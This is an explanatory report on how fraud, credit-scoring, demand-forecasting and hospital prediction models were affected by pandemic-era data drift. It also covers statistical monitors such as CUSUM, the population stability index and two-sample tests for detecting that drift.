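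The Saturday rule was also a rough guess about behaviour, made because daily patterns of use in lockdown resembled those of an ordinary Saturday. Alone, it was the least accurate method in the table for the first month, but adding it to the mixture reduced the error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because it predicted too little demand when the other methods predicted too much. Adding it no longer helped in the second period.

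All these figures come from a test on past data. The researchers used recorded temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which removes one source of error that a supplier faces in practice.

Another remedy was to give the model data on people's movements, which distinguish a Tuesday in lockdown from any other Tuesday, as calendar and weather data cannot. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that adding mobility data improved the accuracy of forecasts during lockdown by nearly 25–40%, or two to four percentage points. The researchers needed very few observations from the lockdown to fit the correction.

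### When capacity was the limit

Better forecasts were less useful to companies that could not handle the predicted demand. GeekWire reported in October 2020 that a surge in sales rivalling the holiday season had caught Amazon unprepared that spring. The company had a program to decide what to stock when warehouse space runs short. Before the pandemic, Amazon ran it for perhaps two countries, eight weeks a year, according to the company's article *How peak events like Prime Day helped Amazon navigate the pandemic*. During the pandemic, Amazon ran it for about a dozen countries all year round.

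Amazon also changed its inventory software to prioritize goods that customers needed quickly, such as baby food, over those that could wait, such as camera lenses. It did not publish its forecast errors, so how much its models contributed to the disruption remains unknown.

A shop that cannot get more stock can still limit how much each customer buys. Adulyasak and colleagues cite a study in which a data-driven tool could have increased access to essential products by about 57% during heavy panic buying. They stress that purchase limits work best when a shop sets them early, while it still has plenty to sell.

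### Why fast feedback helped

These companies could see their errors because they learned the outcomes quickly. A shopper reports a missing item within hours of the order, and the French grid publishes consumption for every half hour. The companies then used the same outcomes as new training data to repair their models.

People still had to review the results and act on them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, staff at the clothing maker Hanesbrands, which had more than 100,000 forecasting models, began checking reports of unusual results weekly instead of monthly. DoorDash could count its orders every half hour, yet in mid-September it was still testing its retrained model on half of its predictions.

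Delivery-time models still need human correction. *Part 4* of a series on DoorDash's intern projects (Wei, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) describes how local disruptions can make the company's estimates inaccurate. Human operators then add minutes or switch on a "storm mode" that calculates the addition from the supply of drivers and the distance to the customer. Because the operators can also be wrong, another program compares the estimates with actual delivery times and reports any manual addition that is making the estimates less accurate.

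Instacart could not have made its repair with a long feedback delay. If the company had learned only after 30 days whether shoppers had found an item, its newest outcome data on 25 March 2020 would have dated from late February, before the rush began. A training window covering the last ten days would have contained no outcomes.

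## Fraud detection and credit scoring

Banks rarely learn the outcomes of their decisions as fast as Instacart did. Card fraud can take weeks to be reported, and borrowers can take a year or more to default. A bank that declines a payment often never finds out whether it was fraudulent, and in 2020 a US law changed what lenders reported when borrowers stopped paying. Retraining on the newest data had helped Instacart, but it was riskier for fraud and credit models because their newest data were incomplete or misleading.

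### When most spending looks unusual

Many fraud systems look for spending that does not fit a customer's habits. If someone who has only used a card in local shops suddenly buys a laptop online, a thief may have the card number. In spring 2020, a great many honest customers started making purchases like this. Visa's 2020 guide *How fraud is shifting and how to respond* warned banks that almost all spending was now out of pattern and forecast a spike in false positives, which are genuine payments flagged as fraud.

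Because fraud is rare, even a small rise in the false positive rate produces many extra alerts. The table shows the effect of a rise from 0.5% to 2% for a model that catches 80% of the fraud in one million payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent.

| | False positive rate 0.5% | False positive rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments flagged | 800 | 800 |
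| Genuine payments flagged | 4,995 | 19,980 |
| All payments flagged | 5,795 | 20,780 |
| Precision | 13.8% | 3.8% |

The model catches as much fraud as before and passes 98% of genuine payments, but only one alert in 26 is now correct, down from one in seven. Precision would have stayed at its old level only if fraud had quadrupled to 0.4% of payments.

If analysts check the alerts by hand and have time for 5,795, they can now review only 28% of them. If they picked alerts at random, they would find 223 of the 800 frauds. They would find more by starting with the highest scores, provided the scores still rank payments well.

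If the system declines flagged payments automatically, its mistakes harm honest customers. Suppose that blocking a fraud saves the bank $100 and declining a genuine payment costs it $10 in lost business. The model then saves the bank about $30,000 per million payments at the lower false positive rate, but costs it about $120,000 at the higher rate. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com, points out that the true cost of a wrongly declined payment is hard to know because it includes damage to the company's reputation.

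Banks could not simply make their systems less sensitive, because criminals were changing their behaviour too. Visa's consultants thought the biggest risk might be account testing, in which fraudsters send large numbers of payment requests to discover which card numbers work. The surge in online shopping made these requests harder to notice. Tax and colleagues use the term adversarial drift for changes that criminals make to get past a model. The change in honest customers' behaviour was natural drift, but a model that flags anything new will flag both.

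The fourfold rise in the example is an assumption. Visa, which sells fraud tools, gives no measured rate. WatersTechnology's *AI Fraud Systems Frazzled by Covid-19* reported that changes in customer behaviour were causing banks' machine learning systems to produce false positives. Featurespace, which sells fraud detection, had reported no serious trouble. One would expect more false positives when habits change, but nobody published figures showing how many more there were.

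### Declined payments have no outcome

Figures are lacking partly because a bank cannot easily count its own false positives. Baudains, writing for the data management site Dataversity, distinguishes two ways of using a fraud model. In "detection mode" the system flags a suspicious payment but lets it through, so the bank usually finds out later whether the model was right. In "intervention mode" the system stops the payment, so nobody learns what would have happened. This is the problem of selective labels, in which a company sees outcomes only for the cases its system let through and so cannot check its refusals.

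Selective labels can hide a failure like the one in the example of a million payments. Suppose the system declines every payment it flags and misses 200 frauds, which customers report over the following weeks. Those 200 are 0.0201% of approved payments at the lower false positive rate and 0.0204% at the higher one. By this measure the model is working almost as well as before, although it now declines 15,000 more genuine payments.

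The bank can see that it is declining 2.1% of payments instead of 0.6%, but a wave of fraud might have the same effect. If the false positive rate had stayed at 0.5%, that many declines would require nearly 20,000 attempted frauds, and the model would miss about 4,000 of them. Customers would eventually report the missed frauds. According to Tax and colleagues, notifications from outside the company take days to weeks to arrive, while findings from its own investigators take minutes to days.

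Declined payments also cause trouble when the bank retrains its model, because the bank only suspects that they were fraudulent. Tax and colleagues argue that it should not treat this suspicion as a label. If it does, the new model will learn the old one's mistakes, such as treating a first online grocery order as a sign of theft. If the bank leaves declined payments out, the training data will contain few examples of the purchases that the old model got wrong.

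One solution is a control group, a random share of payments that the bank approves whatever their score. With a control group of 1%, about 58 of the flagged payments would go through at the lower false positive rate and 208 at the higher one. Around eight would be fraudulent in either case. The bank would see precision fall from about 14% to 4%, and the eight frauds would cost $800 at the earlier figure of $100 each. With so few frauds, the estimate would be rough, and the bank would still have to wait for customers to report them.

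To get labels faster, Baudains suggests that analysts review a sample of declined payments, or that the bank ask customers whether they made the payments. Analysts can be wrong, though, and many customers do not reply. Tax and colleagues describe a method that trains one model on investigators' quick findings and another on the reports that arrive later, so the company can use both sets of labels.

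Even the labels that did arrive in 2020 may have been less reliable than usual. Visa's consultants cited a Wall Street Journal report from June that US cardholders were disputing two to three times as many transactions as before. The consultants expected some customers to challenge legitimate payments because they were short of money, regretted a purchase or did not recognise a shop's name on their statement. If a bank recorded all of these disputes as fraud, its next model would learn to flag legitimate purchases as fraud.

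### What "current" came to mean

Credit scoring had a similar problem with its records, but a deliberate policy caused it. Credit bureaus are companies that collect repayment records from US lenders and use them to calculate scores. The Equifax Risk Score, which most of the research below uses, predicts how likely a borrower is to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next 24 months, so feedback can be delayed by up to two years. Payment history is the most important input to the rival FICO score and makes up 35% of the calculation, according to FICO's *Student loan borrowers at risk of delinquency when payments resume*.

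In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, a relief law that gave many borrowers a right to forbearance, an agreed pause in payments. People with federally backed mortgages could ask for it, while student loans held by the Department of Education went into forbearance automatically. Lenders may normally report a loan in forbearance as past due, but the Act required them to report it as "current", meaning the borrower was up to date.

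Goodman, Li and colleagues' *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (2021) explains that the rule expressly covered the Department of Education's student loans and any other loans that were current when forbearance began. In practice, it also seems to have covered some loans that were already delinquent, meaning the borrower had missed payments. Practice varied among the companies that collect mortgage payments. *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, found that about 30% of mortgages that were delinquent before forbearance kept that status. The companies reported most of the others as current, sometimes without receiving any payment, but still showed them as delinquent in reports to investors.

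"Current" had meant that a borrower was paying as agreed, but in 2020 it also covered borrowers who were paying nothing. The same input no longer implied the same risk, which is concept drift. Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) estimated in the Boston Fed paper *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* that 5.2% of households with one mortgage were current but not paying in September 2020. In the quarter of households with the lowest credit scores, the share was about 10%.

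Suppose that 2% of the borrowers who were paying would later fall seriously behind, along with 20% of those who were not. With 5.2% of "current" borrowers not paying, the overall rate would be 2.9%. A model trained to predict 2% would underestimate the risk of the whole group by about a third, and the risk of the borrowers who were not paying by a factor of ten.

The rule protected borrowers' records, as Congress intended. Kowalik and colleagues estimate that missing a quarter's mortgage payments lowered a household's credit score by about 11 to 14 points in 2019, but by only about one point under forbearance in 2020.

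Liberty Street Economics' *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021) reports that between March 2020 and March 2021 the average credit score rose by 14 points for mortgage borrowers who took forbearance and by 7 points for those who never did. Borrowers who took forbearance gained more because each month in it counted as another month of regular payment. Subprime mortgage borrowers, those with scores below 620, gained 57 points on average. Some of that gain might have come anyway, since people with unusually low scores tend to recover.

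When borrowers entered forbearance, those whose delinquent loans became "current" saw their credit scores rise by an average of 48 points, while those who had been up to date saw no change, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Following Borrowers through Forbearance* (2020).

The May 2021 post also reports that only 0.9% of mortgage borrowers were seriously delinquent in credit records, but another 2.9% were in forbearance and not paying. The New York Fed's economists warned that credit scores might become a weaker signal of creditworthiness, at least for a time.

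### Why scores rose

Economists disagreed about how much of the rise in scores was due to forbearance. Goodman and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board found that the share of borrowers with subprime scores, which had been falling for years, began to fall faster in March 2020. They attributed the faster decline largely to the forbearance rules, and less to income support and reduced spending. Scores rose most for the lowest-scoring borrowers. Among the bottom quarter, delinquency fell most for mortgages and student loans, the debts for which the law required forbearance.

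Kowalik and colleagues instead attributed most of the rise to lower credit card use. The average household score in their study was about 712 before the pandemic and seven points higher by September 2020. Utilisation, the share of their card limits that people were using, mattered most. A fall of 10 percentage points in utilisation was associated with a rise of about 9 points in the score. They estimated that falling utilisation explained about 30% of the increase in the second quarter of 2020 for the tenth of households with the lowest scores, and 40–45% for the rest.

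They also calculated how much forbearance had contributed. Fewer than 2% of households were in mortgage forbearance and not paying. Without the rule, each would have lost about 13 points, so the average score would have risen between March and June by

4.4 − 0.02 × 13 = 4.14 points

instead of 4.4. On this estimate, the protection accounts for only about 6% of the rise.

This calculation counts the points that borrowers did not lose, but not those they gained when a delinquent loan became current. It also excludes student loans, where these gains were large. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) found that the median score of borrowers with a delinquent student loan not yet in default rose from 501 to 575 in a year. If 2% of households had gained 74 points this way, the average score would have risen by about 1.5 points, a fifth of the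 increase by September. The 2% is only an illustration, because no published figure gives the actual share.

The two explanations overlap, because people who skip a mortgage payment can use the money to pay down a credit card. By March 2021, mortgage borrowers who had taken forbearance had cut their card balances by 23%, or about $2,100 each, while other mortgage borrowers had cut theirs by 15%, or $900, according to the New York Fed's post on mortgage forbearance. Forbearance may therefore have indirectly caused part of the rise that Kowalik and colleagues attribute to lower card use. Their estimate leaves more than half of the rise unexplained.

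The meaning of a higher score depends on its cause. Someone who pays off a credit card with a stimulus cheque does owe less, though perhaps only briefly, whereas someone whose missed payments count as paid is no safer a borrower than before. The Boston Fed's estimates are good evidence that lower card use did more than the forbearance rule to raise the average score. But Kowalik and colleagues agree that the rule made individual scores less informative, and they advised lenders to monitor the affected households more closely.

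Lenders could not have learned to expect this from the Great Recession. Zhang and Ding (2024), in *Consumer Credit Score Dynamics During the COVID-19 Pandemic and the Great Recession*, tracked the 10th-percentile consumer credit score. It fell from 526 to 518 between mid-2007 and early 2009, but rose from 535 to 561 between early 2020 and mid-2021, despite record unemployment early in the pandemic.

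Lenders did not fully trust the higher scores at first. Goodman and colleagues found that banks had tightened their standards, and that the share of low-scoring applicants who obtained new credit fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low through 2020. Higher scores were later associated with more credit. Zhang and Ding found that by early 2023, people who had moved from the middle category of scores (620 to 719) into the top one had gained an average of $8,193 in card limits, compared with $5,269 for those who stayed in the middle. The share with a mortgage had risen by 11 percentage points among those who moved up and by 4.5 points among those who stayed. Zhang and Ding do not claim that the higher scores caused these differences, and a new mortgage or a higher card limit can itself affect a score.

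### The rise in card delinquencies

Credit card delinquency fell to a record low early in the pandemic and began to rise in the third quarter of 2021. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) shows that it had reached or passed its pre-pandemic level by early 2023. By the third quarter of 2024 the rate was about 1.25 percentage points higher still, according to *Predicting Credit Card Delinquency Rates* (Barnes, Bopst and Driscoll, 2025). It levelled off in 2025. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported in *Credit Card Limits Climb $115 Billion as Delinquencies Ease* that the cards behind much of the rise were contributing less to serious delinquency.

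The rise had other causes, so it does not prove that scores had been too high. Adams and colleagues point to growing card debt and looser lending standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, concluded in 2024 that lenders had issued cards to riskier people. In *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?*, Stavins (2025) tested this with data from large banks. Nearly 6% of accounts opened in 2022 were delinquent after a year, compared with just over 4% of those opened in 2019. New cardholders in 2021 and 2022 also had lower scores than those from shortly before the pandemic, so the banks were accepting more risk even by their own measure. If the scores were inflated as well, the banks had taken on more risk than they realised. Stavins found that the loosening had since reversed.

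A better test is to follow the people whose scores went up. In *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*, Sánchez and Mori (2023) took people whose score had been below 600 three years earlier but above 600 one year earlier, and compared their card delinquency rate with everyone's in each quarter since 2003. After the pandemic, the gap became wider than in the past and stayed wider. A rise above 600 during the pandemic thus seems to have been a weaker sign of recovery than the same rise in earlier years. They call the evidence suggestive, and their comparison does not distinguish people who had been in forbearance from those who had paid off their cards.

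The credit bureau TransUnion measured the error by studying people who took out unsecured personal loans in the third quarter of 2021 after recently moving up to a higher score category. Some of them missed payments about as often as people with scores 25 points lower had before the pandemic, according to Auto Remarketing's *TransUnion study*.

### Scores that still ranked borrowers

The same TransUnion study concluded that credit scores still worked "extremely well" for ranking borrowers by risk, according to Fox Business' *Pandemic boost to consumer credit is quickly turning sour for some borrowers*. TransUnion sells credit scores, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but figures from Federal Reserve researchers support it. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) calculated the share of card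 balances at least 30 days past due in the third quarter of 2023. It grouped borrowers by their scores a year earlier and then, for comparison, by their scores at the end of 2019.

| Score category | Delinquent, by score a year earlier | Delinquent, by score at the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Subprime (below 620) | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Near prime (620–719) | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Prime (720 and above) | 1.0% | 1.4% |

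People with higher scores were much less likely to be behind on their cards. The newer scores separated the categories more sharply than the old ones, as expected, since they included almost three more years of information. Stavins likewise found that the fifth of cardholders with the lowest FICO scores drove the rise in delinquency in 2022 and 2023.

These results are weak evidence about scores in 2020, when forbearance was most common, because the recent scores in the table date from 2022. By then, many borrowers had left forbearance and their records had begun to show missed payments again. The categories are also very broad, so a score could be 25 points too high without changing the order of the three rates.

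Driscoll and colleagues made the comparison to warn against a different mistake, that of reading the high subprime rate as a sign of widespread distress. As scores rose, the subprime category shrank from about 23% of borrowers to 18%. If 10 of 100 subprime borrowers are behind on payments, the rate is 10%. If 25 of the safer borrowers then move up a category, and one of them is behind, the rate among the remaining 75 rises to 12%, even though nobody has become less likely to pay.

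A lender can lose money even when its credit score ranks borrowers correctly. Suppose a lender earns $60 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $800 on one that defaults, so it breaks even when about 7% of borrowers default. It sets its cutoff at a score of 660, where the default rate used to be 5%, and expects to make an average of $17 per loan there. If people who have recently risen to 660 default at a rate of 8%, the lender loses an average of about $9 per loan to them. The score is no longer well calibrated for this group, even if people who score 700 are still safer than people who score 660.

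Instacart could respond to a similar problem by raising its threshold. If a lender raised its minimum credit score from 660 to 685, it would turn away borrowers whose scores had risen misleadingly, but also profitable borrowers whose 660 was still accurate. To tell them apart, it would need information that the score does not contain, such as a borrower's score before the pandemic or whether the borrower had kept paying during forbearance. Mortgage payments would not have been hard to check, because a balance that stops falling usually means that nobody is paying. Kowalik and colleagues identified their households this way.

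Retraining the model on recent outcomes could have made the problem worse. A credit model learns to predict reported delinquencies, and the forbearance rule suppressed those reports, as Congress intended. A developer who used the newest records in 2021 would have seen unusually few defaults among borrowers with low scores, and the new model would have rated those borrowers as less risky. Selective labels are also a problem in credit, as they are in fraud, because a lender never sees how the applicants it refused would have repaid. When banks tightened their standards in 2020, they left later models with fewer risky borrowers to learn from.

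Student loan records remained altered until 2025. Borrowers had to start paying again before then, but the government did not report missed payments to the credit bureaus during a transition period. *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble*, from the New York Fed (Haughwout, Lee and colleagues, 2025), combines Education Department figures with credit records and estimates that 15.6% of student loan balances, owed by 9.7 million people, were past due when the transition ended in autumn 2024. It puts the official delinquency rate below 1% until reporting resumed in early 2025, when the rate jumped to nearly 8%. Before the pandemic, a newly reported student loan delinquency had lowered scores of 760 or more by an average of 171 points. A bank could therefore have approved a borrower with a score of 760 in 2024 and learned only a year later that the score would have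 been about 590 if all missed payments had been reported.

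## How organisations noticed the change

A lender that waits for defaults to check its model may learn a year too late that the model is wrong. In 2020, organisations whose outcomes took time to arrive had to rely on other warnings, mainly the news, staff complaints and reports of unusual model output. These warnings came sooner but did not show how much accuracy a model had lost.

The best-measured case is a hospital model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained about the number. Published figures suggest that a simple statistical monitor could have raised an alarm around the same time or a few days earlier, but only if it had tracked the right quantity.

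### Where the warnings came from

The most direct warning is a fall in accuracy. Instacart saw one quickly, because its shoppers reported missing items within hours. A bank waits much longer for outcomes and may then have too few to judge accuracy. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that accepts 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% over 12 months. After a year, the bank can compare the actual number of defaults with the expected five. But even if the model is accurate, the number will vary by chance, falling between one and nine about 97% of the time. If the true default rate had risen to 8%, the bank would probably not notice.

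An exception report lists the models whose output looks unusual. Hanesbrands switched from monthly to weekly or more frequent exception reports on its more than 100,000 models, then used the results to update and test models for 2021, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. If a change is equally likely to begin on any day, moving from monthly to weekly reports cuts the average wait for the next report from about 15 days to three or four.

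More frequent reporting also produces more false exceptions. If each report wrongly lists 1% of 100,000 models, it has 1,000 false entries even when nothing has changed, and weekly reports produce over 4,000 a month. In a regime change, the length of the list may be more informative than any single entry. A jump from 1,000 exceptions to 30,000 is unlikely to result from many products changing independently at the same time.

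Hospitals have mostly relied on complaints. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) describes user reports as the default way of learning that a clinical model needs attention. Users can notice when a tool with accurate predictions has stopped being useful, which an accuracy metric would miss. However, busy clinicians have to find time to complain, patients may be harmed first, and people who have seen a model fail may stop trusting it. Complaints also require visible output, and the cancer algorithm described earlier gave doctors no alert when it missed a patient.

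The news could give the earliest warning. A retailer could learn that the government had closed the shops before analysing any sales data, and the EDF researchers used the date of the French lockdown to restart their correction. Some companies also looked for outside data on how demand was changing. Ford's analysts used trip data from connected vehicles, air pollution levels and car-related internet searches. Ford's data director, Craig Brabec, told MIT Sloan Management Review that some of these might not predict car sales but seemed at least to move in parallel with them.

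Organisations cannot tell from the news which models an event will affect. Davis and colleagues recommend having a team that follows technical and clinical developments and works out in advance which models depend on what is about to change. They concede that this takes a lot of expert time and that no team can foresee every shift.

| Warning | When it can arrive | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
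| Outcome metric | After the feedback delay | Errors in cases without outcomes, such as declined payments |
| Exception report | At the next scheduled report | Wrong output that looks normal |
| Staff complaint | Once people find the output odd or burdensome | Failures that nobody sees |
| Outside news | Possibly before the data change | Local changes, and which models an event affects |

### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals

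The Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, gives hospital patients a score from 0 to 100, which represents their percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital used an alert threshold of 6, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Nurses reported that there were too many alerts, so the hospital paused them between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

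In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) investigated whether alerts had really increased. They collected scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020 and aligned them by the date of the first COVID-19 case. They applied a threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day, and 953 (9%) triggered an alert. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients, and 1,363 (21%) triggered an alert. Alerts had risen by 43% while the number of patients had fallen by 35%. Two weeks later, there were 1,504 alerts a day. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals but varied more at smaller ones.

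The nurses were right that alerts had increased, but this does not prove that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept many healthier patients away. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert and nothing else had changed, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been a share of 14%. The cancellations could therefore explain less than half of the rise from 9% to 21%, and they could not explain the 410 additional alerts. Those had to come from sicker patients, a change in what the scores meant, or both.

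Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) called the alerts "spurious" in a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, and wrote that the shift had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". This would be concept drift, since a fever that once suggested a bacterial infection might now be due to COVID-19. One of the letter's authors chaired the committee that turned the model off, and so knew the case well. But the letter gives no error rates, and Wong and colleagues, whose study appeared four months later, did not measure accuracy.

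The rise in daily alerts from 953 to 1,363 does not show whether the alerts became less accurate. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent validation of the model found that only 12% of its alerts were correct and that it caught 33% of sepsis cases. At that rate, about 114 of the original 953 alerts would have been correct. When the total rose to 1,363, the number of correct alerts could have stayed at 114, lowering the share to 8%, or risen to about 164, keeping the share at 12%.

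Even accurate alerts can be a problem when staff are overstretched. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave of COVID-19 died or needed a transfer to intensive care, so many alerts may have been for patients in real danger. But hospitals had designed many of their responses to these alerts for bacterial sepsis, and these may not have suited patients with COVID-19. The added workload was a reason to reconsider the alerts whether or not the model had become less accurate.

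### A running total of deviations

A hospital could have monitored the alerts with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page devised in 1954 for quality control. It keeps a running total S of how far a quantity has risen above its usual level:

S = max(0, previous S + x − baseline − k)

Here x is the latest observation and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Observations above the baseline plus k add to S, and lower ones reduce it, though never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. A small rise that lasts will eventually trigger an alarm, while the effect of a single slightly unusual week fades.

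The table applies this rule to the weekly figures from Wong and colleagues. For the share of patients with alerts, the baseline is 9.2, k is 1 and h is 4, all in percentage points. For the number of alerts, the baseline is 920, k is 100 and h is 400, which keeps k and h the same size relative to the baseline.

| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts per day | Share with alerts | S for the share | S for the number of alerts |
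|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Day 0 (first case) | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | **5.6** | 22 |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 16.4 | 365 |
| Day 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% | 29.2 | **823** |

Bold figures mark the first alarm. The share triggers its first alarm in the week from day 14, when S reaches 0.8 + 15 − 9.2 − 1 = 5.6. The number of alerts, which was then only 13% above its earlier average, triggers one two weeks later. The share responds sooner because it also rises when healthier patients leave. That makes it the better measure of a change in the patients, while the number of alerts is closer to what nurses had to deal with.

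With weekly data, the earlier alarm would have come at the end of day 20. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first case, so the alarm would have come about a week before the pause at most, and might not have come before the nurses' complaints. The comparison is rough because the table combines 24 hospitals and the pause took place at one.

These settings also benefit from hindsight, because anyone who has already seen the data can choose k and h to catch the rise and ignore the weeks before it. With h = 6, the alarm for the share would have come a week later. The study has only eight weeks of data from before the first case, too few to estimate how often the monitor would raise a false alarm in normal times.

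A simpler rule would have detected the change even sooner here. The share had been 9% or 10% in every week up to the first case, so a fixed limit that triggered at 11% would have raised an alarm in the week from day 7. MIT Sloan Management Review recommended that companies borrow such control limits from industrial engineering to monitor their models. CUSUM, however, can catch smaller changes. If the share had settled at 10.7%, it would never have reached the fixed limit, but S would have grown by 0.5 a week and passed 4 in the ninth week.

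### Comparing whole distributions

CUSUM usually follows a single number, such as an average or a share. To compare a whole distribution with an earlier one, lenders often use the population stability index (PSI). A lender divides its customers into groups, for example by score, and calculates

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

where q_j is the share of customers in group j when the lender built the model and P_j is the share now. Du Pisanie and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one.

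The rule of thumb would have made the sepsis case look unremarkable. With just two groups, patients with and without alerts, the change from 9% and 91% to 21% and 79% gives

0.12 × ln(0.21/0.09) − 0.12 × ln(0.79/0.91) ≈ 0.12

This counts as a small change, although the share of patients with alerts had more than doubled. In the week from day 14, when the CUSUM raised its alarm, the index was only 0.03. Splitting the two groups into narrower bands of scores can only raise the index, so a hospital that used all the scores might have seen a clearer signal.

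The index can also raise alarms when nothing has changed. With ten groups and a sample of m new cases, random variation alone produces an average value of about 9/m, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested this by drawing daily samples from an unchanging dataset for 30 simulated days. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm at a PSI threshold of 0.2.

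| Cases per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0.0 |

A two-sample test takes sample size into account. It calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In Singh's experiment, it averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every sample size, and it detected a change on up to 90% of days when Singh shifted people's ages by as much as 20 years. Another test, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity of cases within each sample with the similarity of cases across the two samples. With its default settings, it almost never detected the changes in age.

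Large samples cause a different problem, because a test can detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a lender whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and are 50.5% male now, with 100,000 people in each sample. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a probability of 0.15% that chance would produce such a difference, so the lender would conclude that its customers had changed, though few practitioners would care about half a percentage point. The researchers propose a measure of effect size that does not depend on the number of customers. It is 0.01 in this example, well below the 0.1 they consider important.

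False alarms also become more common when an organisation monitors many inputs. If it tests 14 independent inputs every day and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it will have at least one on about half of all days. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk by the number of tests, which brings the daily risk back to about 5% but makes real changes harder to detect. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results list identical numbers of false alarms with and without it.

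An organisation can avoid much of this by testing the model's outputs instead of its inputs. It then has only one distribution to monitor, and input changes that barely affect the model will not trigger an alarm. Testing outputs, like testing inputs, does not require data on outcomes. But it cannot detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same, as they did on the first evening of the flour rush.

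### A shift that vanished in the average

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The model used 91 inputs, such as laboratory results. They developed it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020. To detect shifts in the data, they applied the maximum mean discrepancy test to the model's outputs, a combination that had worked best in trials with artificial changes.

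The test found no shift between the pooled pandemic data and earlier data. With a rolling 14-day window, it found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 and Ontario's first lockdown. Pooling the data over a longer period had probably diluted the change. For instance, a model that flags 10% of patients in each of five months and 16% in another averages 11% over the six months.

The window has to be short enough to catch a brief change but still include enough cases for a reliable test. Subasri and colleagues chose 14 days partly because the average patient stayed just under two weeks. A small hospital might have too few patients in that time, and Singh's results show how badly a poorly chosen test can perform on small samples.

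The same monitoring gave mixed results for changes in laboratory tests. When two hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin blood test for heart damage, the researchers detected no shift. They did detect shifts at another hospital when the frequency of two other blood tests changed. For patients there with respiratory diseases, the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, fell by 0.12. In this case, changes in how often a hospital ran certain tests disturbed the model more than a planned change of equipment did.

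Subasri and colleagues also let the alarms trigger retraining. In their simulation, this worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. The best results came with an updating interval of 120 days, training data from the previous 60 days and a stricter significance level of 1%. Training for longer made the model lose earlier patterns and fit the new data too closely.

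They report that updating raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. Yet in the same paper, the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the five diagnostic groups the researchers singled out. Updating plausibly helped, but the reported gain is unreliable without further explanation.

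A hospital in April 2020 would also have had less information than the researchers, who compared many combinations of settings after the event. If it had updated its model on 15 April using 60 days of data, the data would have gone back to mid-February, and much of it would have come from before the lockdown. The researchers used 60 days partly to allow for delays in recording outcomes, so a much shorter period might have left too few outcomes to learn from.

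### Speed against false alarms

Each of these monitors needs a threshold. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor slower to detect a real change. Singh warns that engineers who receive too many false alarms start to ignore or disable them, so real changes may go unnoticed if a monitor is too sensitive.

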